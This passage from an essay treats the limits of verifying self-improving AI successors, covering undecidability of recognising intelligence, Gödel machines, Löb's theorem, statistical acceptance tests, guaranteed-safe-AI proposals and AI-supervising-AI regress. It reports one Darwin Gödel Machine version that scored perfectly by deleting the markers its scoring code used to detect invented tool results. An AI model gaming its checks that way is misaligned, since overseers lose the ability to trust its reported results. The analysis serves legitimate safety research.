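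Fox thinks the question of whether intelligence is decidable will stay open until somebody defines intelligence more precisely, and he points out that syntactic traits can be undecidable too. For example, "begins with a comment and doubles its input" is syntactic, because deleting the comment removes the trait without changing the outputs. But a checker for this trait would also let us check any program for doubling, which is undecidable, because we could add a comment to the program first.

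Fox does offer a way to prove that some syntactic traits are undecidable. It works for a trait that includes every program with some particular input-output behaviour, plus a finite number of other programs. But if step 1 is true, intelligence can't be a trait of this kind, because some programs with any given behaviour are too slow to count as intelligent. In that case, Fox's method can't settle whether intelligence is decidable, and we need a different one.

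### A fast program that nobody can classify

The following construction applies to Fox's conjecture, though it is not in his paper. Let C be a program that answers every question competently and finishes well within the time limit. As before, P is any program and w is any input for it.

```
Q(x):
    n = length of x
    run P on w for n steps
    if P has halted by then, return a blank
    otherwise return C(x)
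```

Q is always fast, because it runs P for at most n steps, does some bookkeeping, and then takes at most as long as C would. If P never halts on w, Q gives the same answers as C and is competent on every question. If P halts after a million steps, Q returns a blank for every question of a million characters or more. So Q is competent on every question exactly when P never halts on w, and a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it is both fast and competent would solve the halting problem.

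The construction needs a little slack in the time limit, because Q takes longer than C. A small amount is enough, since Q could run P for only as many steps as n has digits, instead of n steps, and that number still grows without end as the questions get longer. The construction would fail only if the limit were so tight that a competent program had no time to do anything else. Fox's conjecture is most plausible when the limit is generous, which leaves plenty of slack.

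So recognition can remain undecidable even if Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Excusing a finite number of mistakes wouldn't help either, because if P ever halts, Q fails on all but finitely many questions.

The same program shows that no algorithm can decide, for every successor that a system A might propose, whether the successor is at least as good as A. If C is A and Q is the proposed successor, then Q is at least as good as A on every question only if P never halts. We can also swap the answers in the program's last two lines, so that it returns blanks until P halts and C's answers after that. This version is more worrying for the engineer, because it might fail every test she gives it and still be competent on longer questions.

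### Does intelligence require answering questions of every length?

If P halts after a trillion steps, Q's first blank comes on a question a trillion characters long. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words, or roughly 40 billion characters, in 80 years. Reading the question would take about 25 such lifetimes. A definition of general intelligence that required competence on questions of every length would exclude all people, who are the standard example of general intelligence.

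One could reply that we often ignore such limits. We say that a child who has learned long addition can add numbers of any length, although she would die before she finished some of them, because her method works for all of them. A computer scientist might want to describe intelligence in the same way, and Legg and Hutter's definition sets no upper limit on how complex an environment can be or how long it lasts. But no environment can give a total reward of more than 1, so the reward an agent loses by failing shrinks towards zero the later the failure starts. On their measure, whether Q is *exactly* as intelligent as C still depends on whether P halts (provided that the blanks reduce Q's reward), but if P halts late enough, their scores are almost equal.

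The construction no longer works if we ask only for competence on questions up to a fixed length, answered within a fixed time. There are finitely many such questions, so in principle we could put them all to B and mark the answers. In practice there are far too many, as there were for the neural network that Melo and colleagues considered. Somebody would also have to be able to mark the answers, which is the difficulty Yampolskiy raised about testing above one's own level.

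The engineer can put only a tiny sample of questions to B, and she can't reliably mark all the answers. For a sensible definition of intelligence, then, these limits are probably the obstacle to recognition, rather than undecidability. More computing power would let her ask more questions but wouldn't necessarily help her mark the answers.

### Performance or explanation

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that examining B's performance, however thoroughly, would not be enough to establish whether B was generally intelligent. He takes general intelligence to be the ability to create new explanations, and thinks that identifying a program as having it requires an explanation of how the program works, not a test of what it does. He points out that a brain cut off from its senses and muscles could go on thinking, although it would have no inputs or outputs to test.

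An older argument, which Legg and Hutter discuss, supports Deutsch. A machine passes the Turing test if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected that a machine could pass without any real intelligence, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table, because with an alphabet of 30 characters, covering every 100-character message would take about 5 × 10^147 entries. But the machine only has to be possible in principle to show that identical behaviour can come from very different programs. If Deutsch is right, general intelligence is a syntactic trait in Fox's sense, for a reason unrelated to speed.

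Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. If it performs well in a wide range of environments, "that is all that matters". They insist on the wide range, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, similarly argue that success at a specific task such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* doesn't measure a machine's intelligence, however complex the task. Human judges aren't reliable either. Legg and Hutter describe a Turing test in which the judges took a person for a machine, and one of them explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare.

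The performance view seems right about what the engineer should worry about, since a table containing everything a superintelligence would say could do as much damage as the superintelligence. But she sees B's performance in only a sample of the wide range of environments, and she needs a reason to think that the rest will be similar. If B answers a thousand varied questions well, it may have a general method, or A may have known the questions and stored the answers. Asking new questions would expose a table of stored answers fairly quickly. But to rule out something like Q, which changes its behaviour only on much longer questions, she has to know how B works. Deutsch is therefore right about the evidence needed to recognise general intelligence, even if his definition of it is wrong.

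An explanation can also show that a program is not generally intelligent, which no number of failed tests can do. If the engineer reads B's 40,000 lines and finds that they are a long table of sensor readings and doses, with the cap at the end, she can be sure that B is only a pump controller. This is much harder with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Fox calls our understanding of today's most advanced systems "pathetic". Until we understand them better, people judging them will depend mostly on tests, whichever definition of intelligence they prefer.

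## Certifying a successor without predicting its actions

An engineer who can neither predict B's doses nor measure its intelligence can still ask for a proof about how B is built. The simplest example is a proof that a line of code caps the dose. People who study self-modifying AI have tried to extend the idea to successors that are safe only because they reason well, where no single line of code guarantees their safety.

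Because smarter systems are unpredictable, Vinge's principle requires an agent designing a smarter agent to approve the design without knowing the exact actions it will take. According to the Alignment Forum page *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers met this requirement by judging how the program searched for moves rather than the moves themselves. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reliably reason this way about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent.

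According to Arbital, the successor's inputs, internal states and outputs should appear in the argument only inside logical quantifiers, such as "for every". So A may prove that B's dose is within the limit for every sensor reading, but it should not have to prove what the dose will be at noon. If A had to work out B's response to each reading before approving B, A would already have done B's job.

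### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, such as a learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. It can rewrite both.
2. It also holds a list of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
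3. The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. They can add only an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines or a recorded fact about the machine's own memory, so none of them can write an invalid step.
4. Such a program may also write a candidate rewrite. A checking routine then looks at the last line of the proof, which must state that running the rewrite at a certain time t has higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
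5. If the line has this form and t has not passed, the machine waits until t and runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on as before" includes searching for other rewrites. If the searcher would probably find a rewrite twice as good within a second, carrying on has a high utility, and the machine can't prove that it should accept the worse rewrite now. Schmidhuber therefore describes every rewrite that passes the test as globally optimal.

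His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs them to be true. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can still prove something false. Suppose an axiom gives a pump's flow as 2 litres a minute when the real flow is 4. Even if no other axiom contradicts it, the machine might use it to prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

The Gödel machine also has to prove more than the engineer asks for, because it has to show that the rewrite is an improvement. It needn't calculate the utility of making the rewrite or of not making it, only show which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber allows a relaxed version in which the machine proves only that the rewrite won't make things worse. In both versions the machine never has to recognise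 general intelligence, because the designers define utility before it starts, but the proof is no help if they define it badly.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a machine waits for a proof of improvement before accepting a successor, it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program succeeds if it returns 1 on input 0, and fails otherwise. To show that program B improves on program A, someone has to prove that B succeeds and that A fails, and A may fail by running forever. No sound proof system can prove that A runs forever in every case where it does, so every such system will leave some real improvements unproved.

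Moser and colleagues also construct a program that a given checker must misjudge. Let A be a program that fails, and let B run the checker on B's own text, then return 0 if the checker accepts B and 1 if it rejects B. Accepting and rejecting B would both be mistakes, but not equally bad ones. A checker that requires a sound proof will reject B and so miss one improvement.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

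A proof that a rewrite is worthwhile has to cover what the new program will do later, including any further rewrites it makes. Schmidhuber correctly points out that any proof of the required statement covers all of this automatically, but the most natural way of finding such a proof fails.

Suppose A acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. B follows the same rule, also using T, but finds proofs faster. A doesn't know what B will do, so it would have to argue in general terms that B takes only actions T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that B's actions are therefore safe. But A can't prove this in T, because T can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

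The logician Martin Löb showed why in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to any system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The argument uses a sentence C that refers to itself, which arithmetic allows:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Let C be the sentence "if T proves C, then S".
3. If T proves C, then T also proves that it proves C, because it can check the proof. Putting C and this fact together, T proves S.
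4. T can carry out step 3 itself, so T proves "if T proves C, then T proves S".
5. Combining this with step 1, T proves "if T proves C, then S". But that is C, so T proves C.
6. By step 3, T proves S.

So T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. Let S be "a dose of 5 is safe at noon". A can use the general argument to approve B's choice of that dose only if A could have proved the dose safe anyway. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for every statement S, it could do so for "0 = 1". It could then prove 0 = 1, and from that, anything.

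Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, like a tile repeated across a floor. An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would then need a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

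The obstacle applies only when the case for B depends on B's own proofs being right. The proof about the cap depends on B's last line, so it would hold even if all of B's reasoning were nonsense. The engineer can also trust T for her own reasons, such as its long record in mathematics, without needing a proof in T that T is reliable. She meets the obstacle if she wants A to hand over to B, and B to its successors, without consulting her, and their safety depends entirely on their reasoning correctly.

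### Attempts to get round Löb's theorem

One repair is to add a stronger assumption. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. They assumed that a "large cardinal" exists, an enormous infinite set whose existence the system's ordinary axioms can't prove. This let them build, inside the system, a mathematical universe in which the ordinary axioms hold, and so derive "if the ordinary axioms prove S, then S". Löb's theorem permits this because the system proving the statement has an axiom that the other lacks. Certifying a successor that also used the new axiom would require a larger cardinal, and they extended the method by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

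Restricting proofs to a practical length doesn't remove the obstacle by itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. He uses it to show how programs that prove things about each other can cooperate.

Another approach changes the logic. Step 3 above requires that T can combine what it proves and can prove that it has proved something. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same features, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences like C. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem and still give what it calls a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief.

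Making trust too easy is also dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, but any day will do. If it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to get the button pressed, it has no reason to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this procrastination paradox alongside Löb's theorem. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without any reason tend to be consistent but put things off forever.

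Reasoning with probabilities is more promising because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Roughly, if the program assumes that a later version of itself will give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. It can therefore rely on a version that has computed for longer, without first working out what that version will conclude. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, the method is far too slow to use, and it produces probabilities rather than a certificate.

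In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) apply probabilities to decisions. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self given the chance. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before knowing their situation. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its results depend only on what it does, not how it is programmed, then it never expects to do better by modifying itself. The proof is a few lines long, but they find the result unsatisfying. An agent that has fixed every future action in one calculation has no later self to trust, and Vinge's principle excludes such agents.

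An agent that makes one choice at a time can get stuck. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it should press red too, though it would rather modify its other self to press green. Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assumption, but they say the agent's trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They replace this with an assumption closer to Vinge's principle: the agent expects whatever action its later self judges best to turn out at least as well as any action it could fix now. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that extends this result, any error in that expectation carries over directly to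 the conclusion, so the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and write that such theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice. I think this kind of trust is also of limited use to the engineer, because an agent that doesn't want to modify its successor will leave the successor's faults in place. If A cares only about the bacteria count, it may be content with a B that also cares only about the bacteria count.

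### Tests in place of proofs

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In 2025 Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which drops the proof because, they argue, proving that most changes are beneficial is impossible in practice. It keeps an archive of programs that use a language model to write code. At each step it picks one, usually a high scorer or one with few descendants, and has that program edit its own code. It tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The language model stays the same, and only the code around it changes. The best score on SWE-bench, one set of these tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

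This brings back the problem of recognising general intelligence, because a test score now has to show which version is better. Zhang and colleagues chose programming tasks because a program needs programming skill to modify itself. That sensibly answers Chalmers's worry that the qualities we test may be unrelated to designing better software, but a program can still find other ways to raise its score. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop the programs from inventing the results of tools they hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results.

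A program's successors can score higher while being able to solve fewer tasks, even if none of them cheats. Moser and colleagues prove this with a sequence of programs taking a timed test. Suppose there are ten tasks. The first program solves all of them, but too slowly, so it scores 0. The next solves one quickly and eight slowly, and fails at the last, so it scores 1 but can solve only nine. After five such steps, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails at the rest. The score has risen at every step, from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

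A statistical acceptance test controls the part of the error that comes from luck. Suppose the engineer wants to reject any successor that would fail on more than one day in 1,000. She tests it on past days drawn at random and accepts it only if it handles all of them. A successor that fails at exactly this rate would pass on n days with probability 0.999^n, so testing on about 3,700 days keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below 2.5%.

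If she did the same for every successor, the risk of a mistake would add up. She can instead allow a 2.5% risk for the first successor, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it for each one after that. The total then stays below 5%, however many successors A proposes. Each halving adds only about 700 tests, and the tenth successor needs about 9,900. Wu and colleagues proposed a system of this type, the Statistical Gödel Machine, in 2025. It accepts a change only when a statistical test shows an improvement at a chosen level of confidence, and it spreads a fixed allowance for error over all the rounds.

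The calculation assumes that future days will resemble past ones and that B can't tell a test from real use. It also covers only how often B fails, not how badly. Moser and colleagues show that randomness can't give a stronger guarantee in general. If a checker that tosses coins were right at least two-thirds of the time about every possible pair of programs, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would always be right, which they have shown to be impossible. A statistical test avoids this limit because its result applies to typical days, not to every pair of programs.

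### Whether a property survives the next rewrite

Proving something about B doesn't establish what B will turn itself into. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine this in general, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

His theorem concerns a rule, R, that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its successor. The successor's outputs must depend only on the original program's outputs, not on how that program is written. Let P be a semantic property that a program stuck in an endless loop lacks. The successor of the endless loop must also lack P, and at least one program with P must have a successor without it. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether R leaves its status with respect to P unchanged.

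The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "R leaves this program's status unchanged". This property is semantic because R depends only on outputs. It is also nontrivial, since the endless loop has it and the program that loses P doesn't. So the property is undecidable.

From this he derives a corollary, the Safety–Generality Dichotomy. A system can have an algorithmic certificate that P will persist only if, from some point on, its successors all compute the same function. He adds that such a system is no longer general.

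The theorem is correct, but the corollary doesn't follow from it. The following counterexample is not in his paper. Let P be "returns an output for every input", where inputs are whole numbers from zero upwards, and let R turn a program p into this one:

```
new(n):
    run p on 0
    if the result is 0 and n > 0, loop forever
    return p(n) + 1
```

R satisfies all the conditions. Two programs with the same outputs have successors with the same outputs. If p never returns an output, neither does its successor. The program that always returns 0 has P but loses it, because its successor returns an output only for the input 0. By the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether R leaves its status unchanged.

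If the first program always returns 1, its successor always returns 2, the next always returns 3, and so on. If a program returns the same number k ≥ 1 for every input, then its result for the input 0 isn't 0, so its successor returns k + 1 for every input. By induction, every program in the sequence has P. No two of them compute the same function, so the system never stops changing, but this two-sentence proof certifies every program in advance.

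Gumbau Mezquita's derivation goes from "no algorithm works for all programs" to "no certificate exists for this sequence of programs", and the counterexample of a program that counts upwards shows that this step is invalid. He could reply that his corollary is meant for general intelligences, which the counting program is not. But his derivation doesn't assume that the programs are intelligent, so he would need another argument to show that general systems in particular can't have lasting certificates.

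The corollary also claims that, for a single step, no algorithm can take a program already known to have P and decide whether its successor will have it. His own example refutes this. P is again "returns an output for every input", and the rule produces a successor that returns an output only for the input 0. No successor has P, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem's hard cases come from programs not already known to have P. His claim is true for some other rules. Suppose the successor copies the old program's outputs until one of them is 7, then loops forever on that input and all later ones. Deciding whether the successor has P would then require deciding whether a program that always halts ever returns 7, which no algorithm can do for all such programs.

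The cap gives a more useful sequence of successors. Suppose A may write any code for B, but a fixed routine then adds the line that caps the dose, and the same routine handles every later rewrite. By induction, no successor ever returns a dose above the limit, however much the rest of the code changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. Here the loss is close to nothing, because a program that already respects the limit returns exactly the same doses with the cap added, so A can still reach every safe pattern of doses. Guaranteeing other properties will limit self-improvement more, particularly if nobody can tell from a single output whether it is acceptable.

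He also objects to issuing a new certificate for every successor, because the new version might act before anyone has finished checking it. That is a good reason to delay running the new version until the check is done. He counts the delay as a loss because the system halts after each change, but the plant can keep running. The engineer has B's text before B runs, so A can go on controlling the pumps while she checks it, and A stays in charge if no proof is found.

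### Who checks the checker

Gumbau Mezquita gives a separate argument against having one AI supervise another. A supervisor that can examine only part of a general system's behaviour will miss some violations, while one that can represent all of it must, he argues, be a general system too, and so will need its own supervisor. The top supervisor is therefore uncertified, however many levels we add. He proves this for supervisors that modify themselves under a rule like R, a condition that fairly describes some proposals to have capable AI systems oversee others.

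Unlike that kind of supervisor, a proof checker doesn't represent what B does at all. It confirms that each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few rules. A checker can be very small. The part of the proof assistant HOL Light on which everything else depends is about 400 lines of code, which a person can read in an afternoon. It can check a proof about a program of any size, written by an author of any intelligence, without modifying itself.

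His argument that a limited supervisor must miss something assumes that the supervisor works by observing outputs. It can observe only finitely many, so a violation could always be among the outputs it hasn't seen. But a proof about B's text can cover every input without anyone running B, just as the proof about the program that counts down to zero does.

The regress therefore stops, but the engineer still has to trust the checker's 400 lines, the computer that runs them, the axioms, and the translation of B's text into the logic. People can examine all of these, and none of them gets more complicated as B gets smarter. Moser and colleagues note that their impossibility results cover only fully automatic checks, not those that consult a person. However, a small checker can't find the proofs. If neither A nor anyone else can find a proof for a successor, the checker will never accept that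 successor, and this may well be the usual outcome for a large neural network.

### Proofs about the physical world

The harder objection is that the proven cap covers only the number B returns. The engineer cares about whether people get ill, and that also depends on the pump, the pipes, the water temperature and how people use the water. To prove anything about illness, somebody has to describe all of these in the same formal language as B's code.

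*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a programme for doing this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the water plant, the model might give the range of possible flows through every pipe and the rate at which chlorine decays. The specification might require the chlorine concentration at every tap to stay between two values, and the certificate would cover every dose B could choose.

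The model can cover a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If nobody knows the flow in a pipe, the model can allow anything between 1 and 5 litres a second, and the proof then has to work for the whole range. Schmidhuber's axioms can similarly describe the environment as one of a set of possible probability distributions. The certificate can also bound the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that none will occur. But a wider range makes the proof harder to find, and if the range is wide enough, there may be no provably safe dose.

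In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the programme can't deliver strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world it uses is accurate. Engineers have good models of some machines, but nobody has a model of the human body that would let us prove a new molecule is harmless. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the present state of the world, which we often can't collect. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these difficulties soon.

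Dickson seems right about new molecules, and about any specification as broad as "does no harm". His argument is weaker for a water plant, where engineers already rely on models of flow and chlorine decay and can measure chlorine levels at the taps. If the measurements leave the range the models allow, the plant can switch to a simple controller that needs no AI. So whether a guarantee is feasible depends heavily on how much of the world the system can affect.

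The programme remains a research agenda. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for related work called Safeguarded AI. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues recommended a mixture of less ambitious measures for the automated improvement loops that people run in practice, including time limits, restrictions on the kinds of update allowed, sandboxes, staged deployment and occasional human checks.

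A world model also has to include every way B could affect the town, which gets harder as B becomes more capable. A model of the dosing pump is enough for a controller that can only set doses. But Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe computer could use its circuits as a radio, and a description of the board and the rules wouldn't include that. If B finds a way to affect the water that the engineers left out of their model, even a proof without errors may not protect the town.

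## How the two limits are related

If the engineer overcame one of these limits, she would not automatically overcome the other. Nobody can list the moves that a modern chess engine will play against a grandmaster, but anyone who knows the rules can tell that the engine is the stronger player by counting its wins.

The cap on B's dose is the reverse case, because the engineer's proof of it would be the same whether the rest of the code was a table of doses or a mind far beyond her own. Even an exact prediction may not show whether B is intelligent. She could run a copy of B, learn exactly what twenty-year water plan it will recommend, and still not know whether the plan is brilliant or foolish.

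Predicting a system's behaviour and recognising its general intelligence overlap. If intelligence means performing well, then calling B generally intelligent means predicting that B will do well at tasks nobody has set it yet. This is a prediction about B's results, but not its actions. So if Vinge's opaque wall hid everything, it would make recognition impossible too, because someone who couldn't predict that a system would usually succeed would have no reason to call it intelligent.

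Applying Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence also requires recognising one. The proof assumes that the system is more intelligent than any person. If the engineer can't tell whether this is true of B, she can't tell whether the proof covers B. Her failure to guess B's doses won't tell her, because the chess program RandomBlue is also hard to predict, and it only plays random moves.

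### Counting "there is" and "for every"

These examples concern single programs. The two limits are much closer to each other in the theorems, which concern algorithms that have to be right about all programs.

Logicians compare undecidable questions using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts them by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check. If harm occurs when a program calls a named routine, as in the harm theorem, a computer can check whether a program does harm within a given number of steps by simulating those steps.

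A program harms people on a given input if it does so within some finite number of steps. Deciding whether this happens is as hard as the halting problem. As with halting, a simulation can confirm that the program does harm but not that it never will.

"Does it never harm anyone, on any input?" is the complementary type of question, since the answer is yes only if, for every input and every number of steps, no harm has occurred by then. One harmful run refutes the claim that a program never harms anyone, but no method confirms the claim for every program of which it is true. The engineer may still find a proof for a particular program but, as with halting, every sound proof system leaves some true claims of this kind unproved.

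A question about competence can combine the two phrases "for every" and "there is". One example is whether a program solves every problem in an infinite family, such as multiplying any two whole numbers. It does if, for every problem, there is a number of steps within which it returns the right answer. To see how hard this is to determine, we can take any program P and write the following one, where x is a pair of numbers.

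```
S(x):
    run P on x
    return the product of the two numbers in x
```

S solves every multiplication if and only if P halts on every such pair. With a checker for competence at multiplication, we could therefore also determine which programs halt on every input, a problem logicians call totality.

Totality is harder than halting in a definite sense. Imagine a device that correctly answers any question about whether a given program halts on a given input. A single query would settle whether a program does harm on one input. A single query would also settle whether it ever does harm. We would write a program that searches through all inputs and running times and stops if it finds a harmful run, and then ask the device whether the search halts. But no program could decide totality for every program, even if it could consult the device as often as it liked. (The device serves only as a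 yardstick. Fox argues that, as far as contemporary physics can tell, no machine will ever compute anything that a Turing machine can't, however intelligent the machine is.)

A known time limit removes most of what has so far made questions about intelligence look harder than questions about behaviour. Suppose we can calculate the program's time limit from the length of its input, and we count it as failing if it takes longer. We can then find out whether it does harm on one input by running it until the time is up. We can also refute the claim that it solves every multiplication by finding one that it gets wrong or hasn't answered by the deadline. However, it remains undecidable whether the program is harmless on all inputs, and whether it solves every multiplication. The program that returned 7 if P had halted shows this for harm, and the timed program Q, which started to return blanks,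 shows it for competence.

The table shows how the two limits are related and includes a question about solving a single problem for comparison. Its entries follow from textbook results in computability theory, provided that a program can check the answers.

| Question about an arbitrary program | No known time limit | Known time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do harm on this one input? | As hard as halting: a run can confirm a yes but not a no | Decidable by running it |
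| Does it solve this one problem? | As hard as halting: a run can confirm a yes but not a no | Decidable by running it |
| Does it never do harm on any input? | The complement of halting: one harmful run refutes it, but no general method confirms it | Undecidable, but one harmful run refutes it |
| Does it solve every problem in an infinite family? | Harder than halting: no general method confirms or refutes it | Undecidable, but one failure refutes it |

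The difficulty of verifying B depends more on whether the engineer is checking one case or all cases than on whether she is checking behaviour or intelligence. She can find out B's dose for one set of readings, or its answer to one test problem, by running B for a minute. To know about every set of readings or every problem, she needs a proof.

When there is no time limit, competence is harder to verify than harmlessness because it requires the program to produce an output. This extra difficulty has little to do with intelligence. "B returns a safe dose for every reading" also requires an output, so it is just as hard to verify as "B solves every multiplication". "B never returns a wrong product" is only as hard to verify as "B never does harm", because B can satisfy it by returning nothing.

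If programs run under a time limit, a checker for either harmlessness or competence on all inputs would give us a checker for the other. To find out whether a program always multiplies correctly, we could write a second program that gives it a multiplication, checks the answer and does harm if the answer is wrong. The second program is harmless exactly when the first is always right. To find out whether a program R is harmless, we could write a program that runs R on the first n inputs before answering the nth multiplication, and answers wrongly if R did harm on any of them. This program gets every multiplication right exactly when R never does harm.

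In this sense, each limit reduces to the other. But the reduction applies to checkers that must work for all programs, and it involves writing new programs. The engineer cannot use it to turn her proof about B's cap into a measure of B's intelligence.

Gumbau Mezquita argues for a closer connection, which he calls the Expressivity Invariant. In his view, whatever makes a system general also prevents any algorithm from certifying the system or any adequate verifier of it. He contrasts narrow AI, which works within theories that an algorithm can decide, with general AI, which needs the arithmetic of whole numbers. An algorithm can indeed settle every first-order statement about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, but no algorithm can do this for whole numbers.

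However, his criterion for generality concerns which computations a system can express, and a 1980s home computer with enough memory could express all of them. The criterion therefore connects certification with being programmable, and a programmable machine can have very little intelligence. He also counts any set of computable functions as an alignment property, except the empty set and the set of all computable functions. "Multiplies correctly" is then an alignment property, so his use of Rice's theorem doesn't show whether harm or competence makes a system hard to verify.

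### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A theorem about checkers connects certification with generality more directly. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that either answers a question or says "don't know". They use three definitions:

- The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
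- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- The system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

One theorem shows that a system that is accurate and trusted by some group cannot be a human-level reasoner. It covers checking whether programs halt, planning, and finding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

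They extend the result to harmful behaviour, for a system A that always finishes and does no harm itself. The proof uses a program much like the one Moser and colleagues wrote to defeat a given checker.

```
G():
    ask A whether G is harmless
    if A answers "harmless", do harm
    otherwise stop
```

If A answered "harmless", G would do harm and the answer would be false. An accurate system therefore never gives this answer, so G is harmless. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument, conclude that G is harmless, and so solve an instance that A can't.

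Retraining A on this example doesn't help for long, because someone can write a new G that calls the retrained system instead. Replacing accuracy with a requirement on probabilities doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems whose stated probability that a program halts must be within 0.25 of the true one. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but for which the system always outputs "don't know".

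The theorem also has a version with a time limit. For any accurate, trusted and deterministic system and any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but the system must output "don't know" about that program unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps. A time limit makes the question about one input decidable, but in the worst case a trustworthy checker can do little better than run for as long as the program is allowed to.

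The theorem is correct, but under its definition of human-level reasoning, a single missed instance disqualifies a system, and people would fail the same test. For example, a program might phone the engineer, ask whether it is harmless, and do harm only if she says yes. If she never makes false claims, she can't say yes, and a colleague who trusts her can work out that the program is harmless. She has then missed an instance that a human can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and they don't claim that people reason better than machines in general.

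The person's advantage over A is also smaller than it looks. A could follow the same argument and state the conclusion as "if A is accurate, then G is harmless", which doesn't trigger the harm. The person drops the "if" because she assumes A is accurate. The difference is that A cannot assume its own accuracy, as with Löb's theorem.

If the definitions are taken strictly, a proof that a checker is accurate would also show that it isn't a human-level reasoner. But both properties concern every possible instance, so this is another result about all cases. If the engineer's checker returns "don't know" for a successor that was written to run the checker on itself, she can refuse that successor. She gives up only that one unusual program, and the checker remains as useful as before for programs that don't run it on themselves.

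### Capability thresholds and safety cases

AI companies have to decide, without an answer that covers all cases, whether to continue training a system or release it. They use two main approaches, one that depends mostly on predicting behaviour and one that depends mostly on recognising general intelligence.

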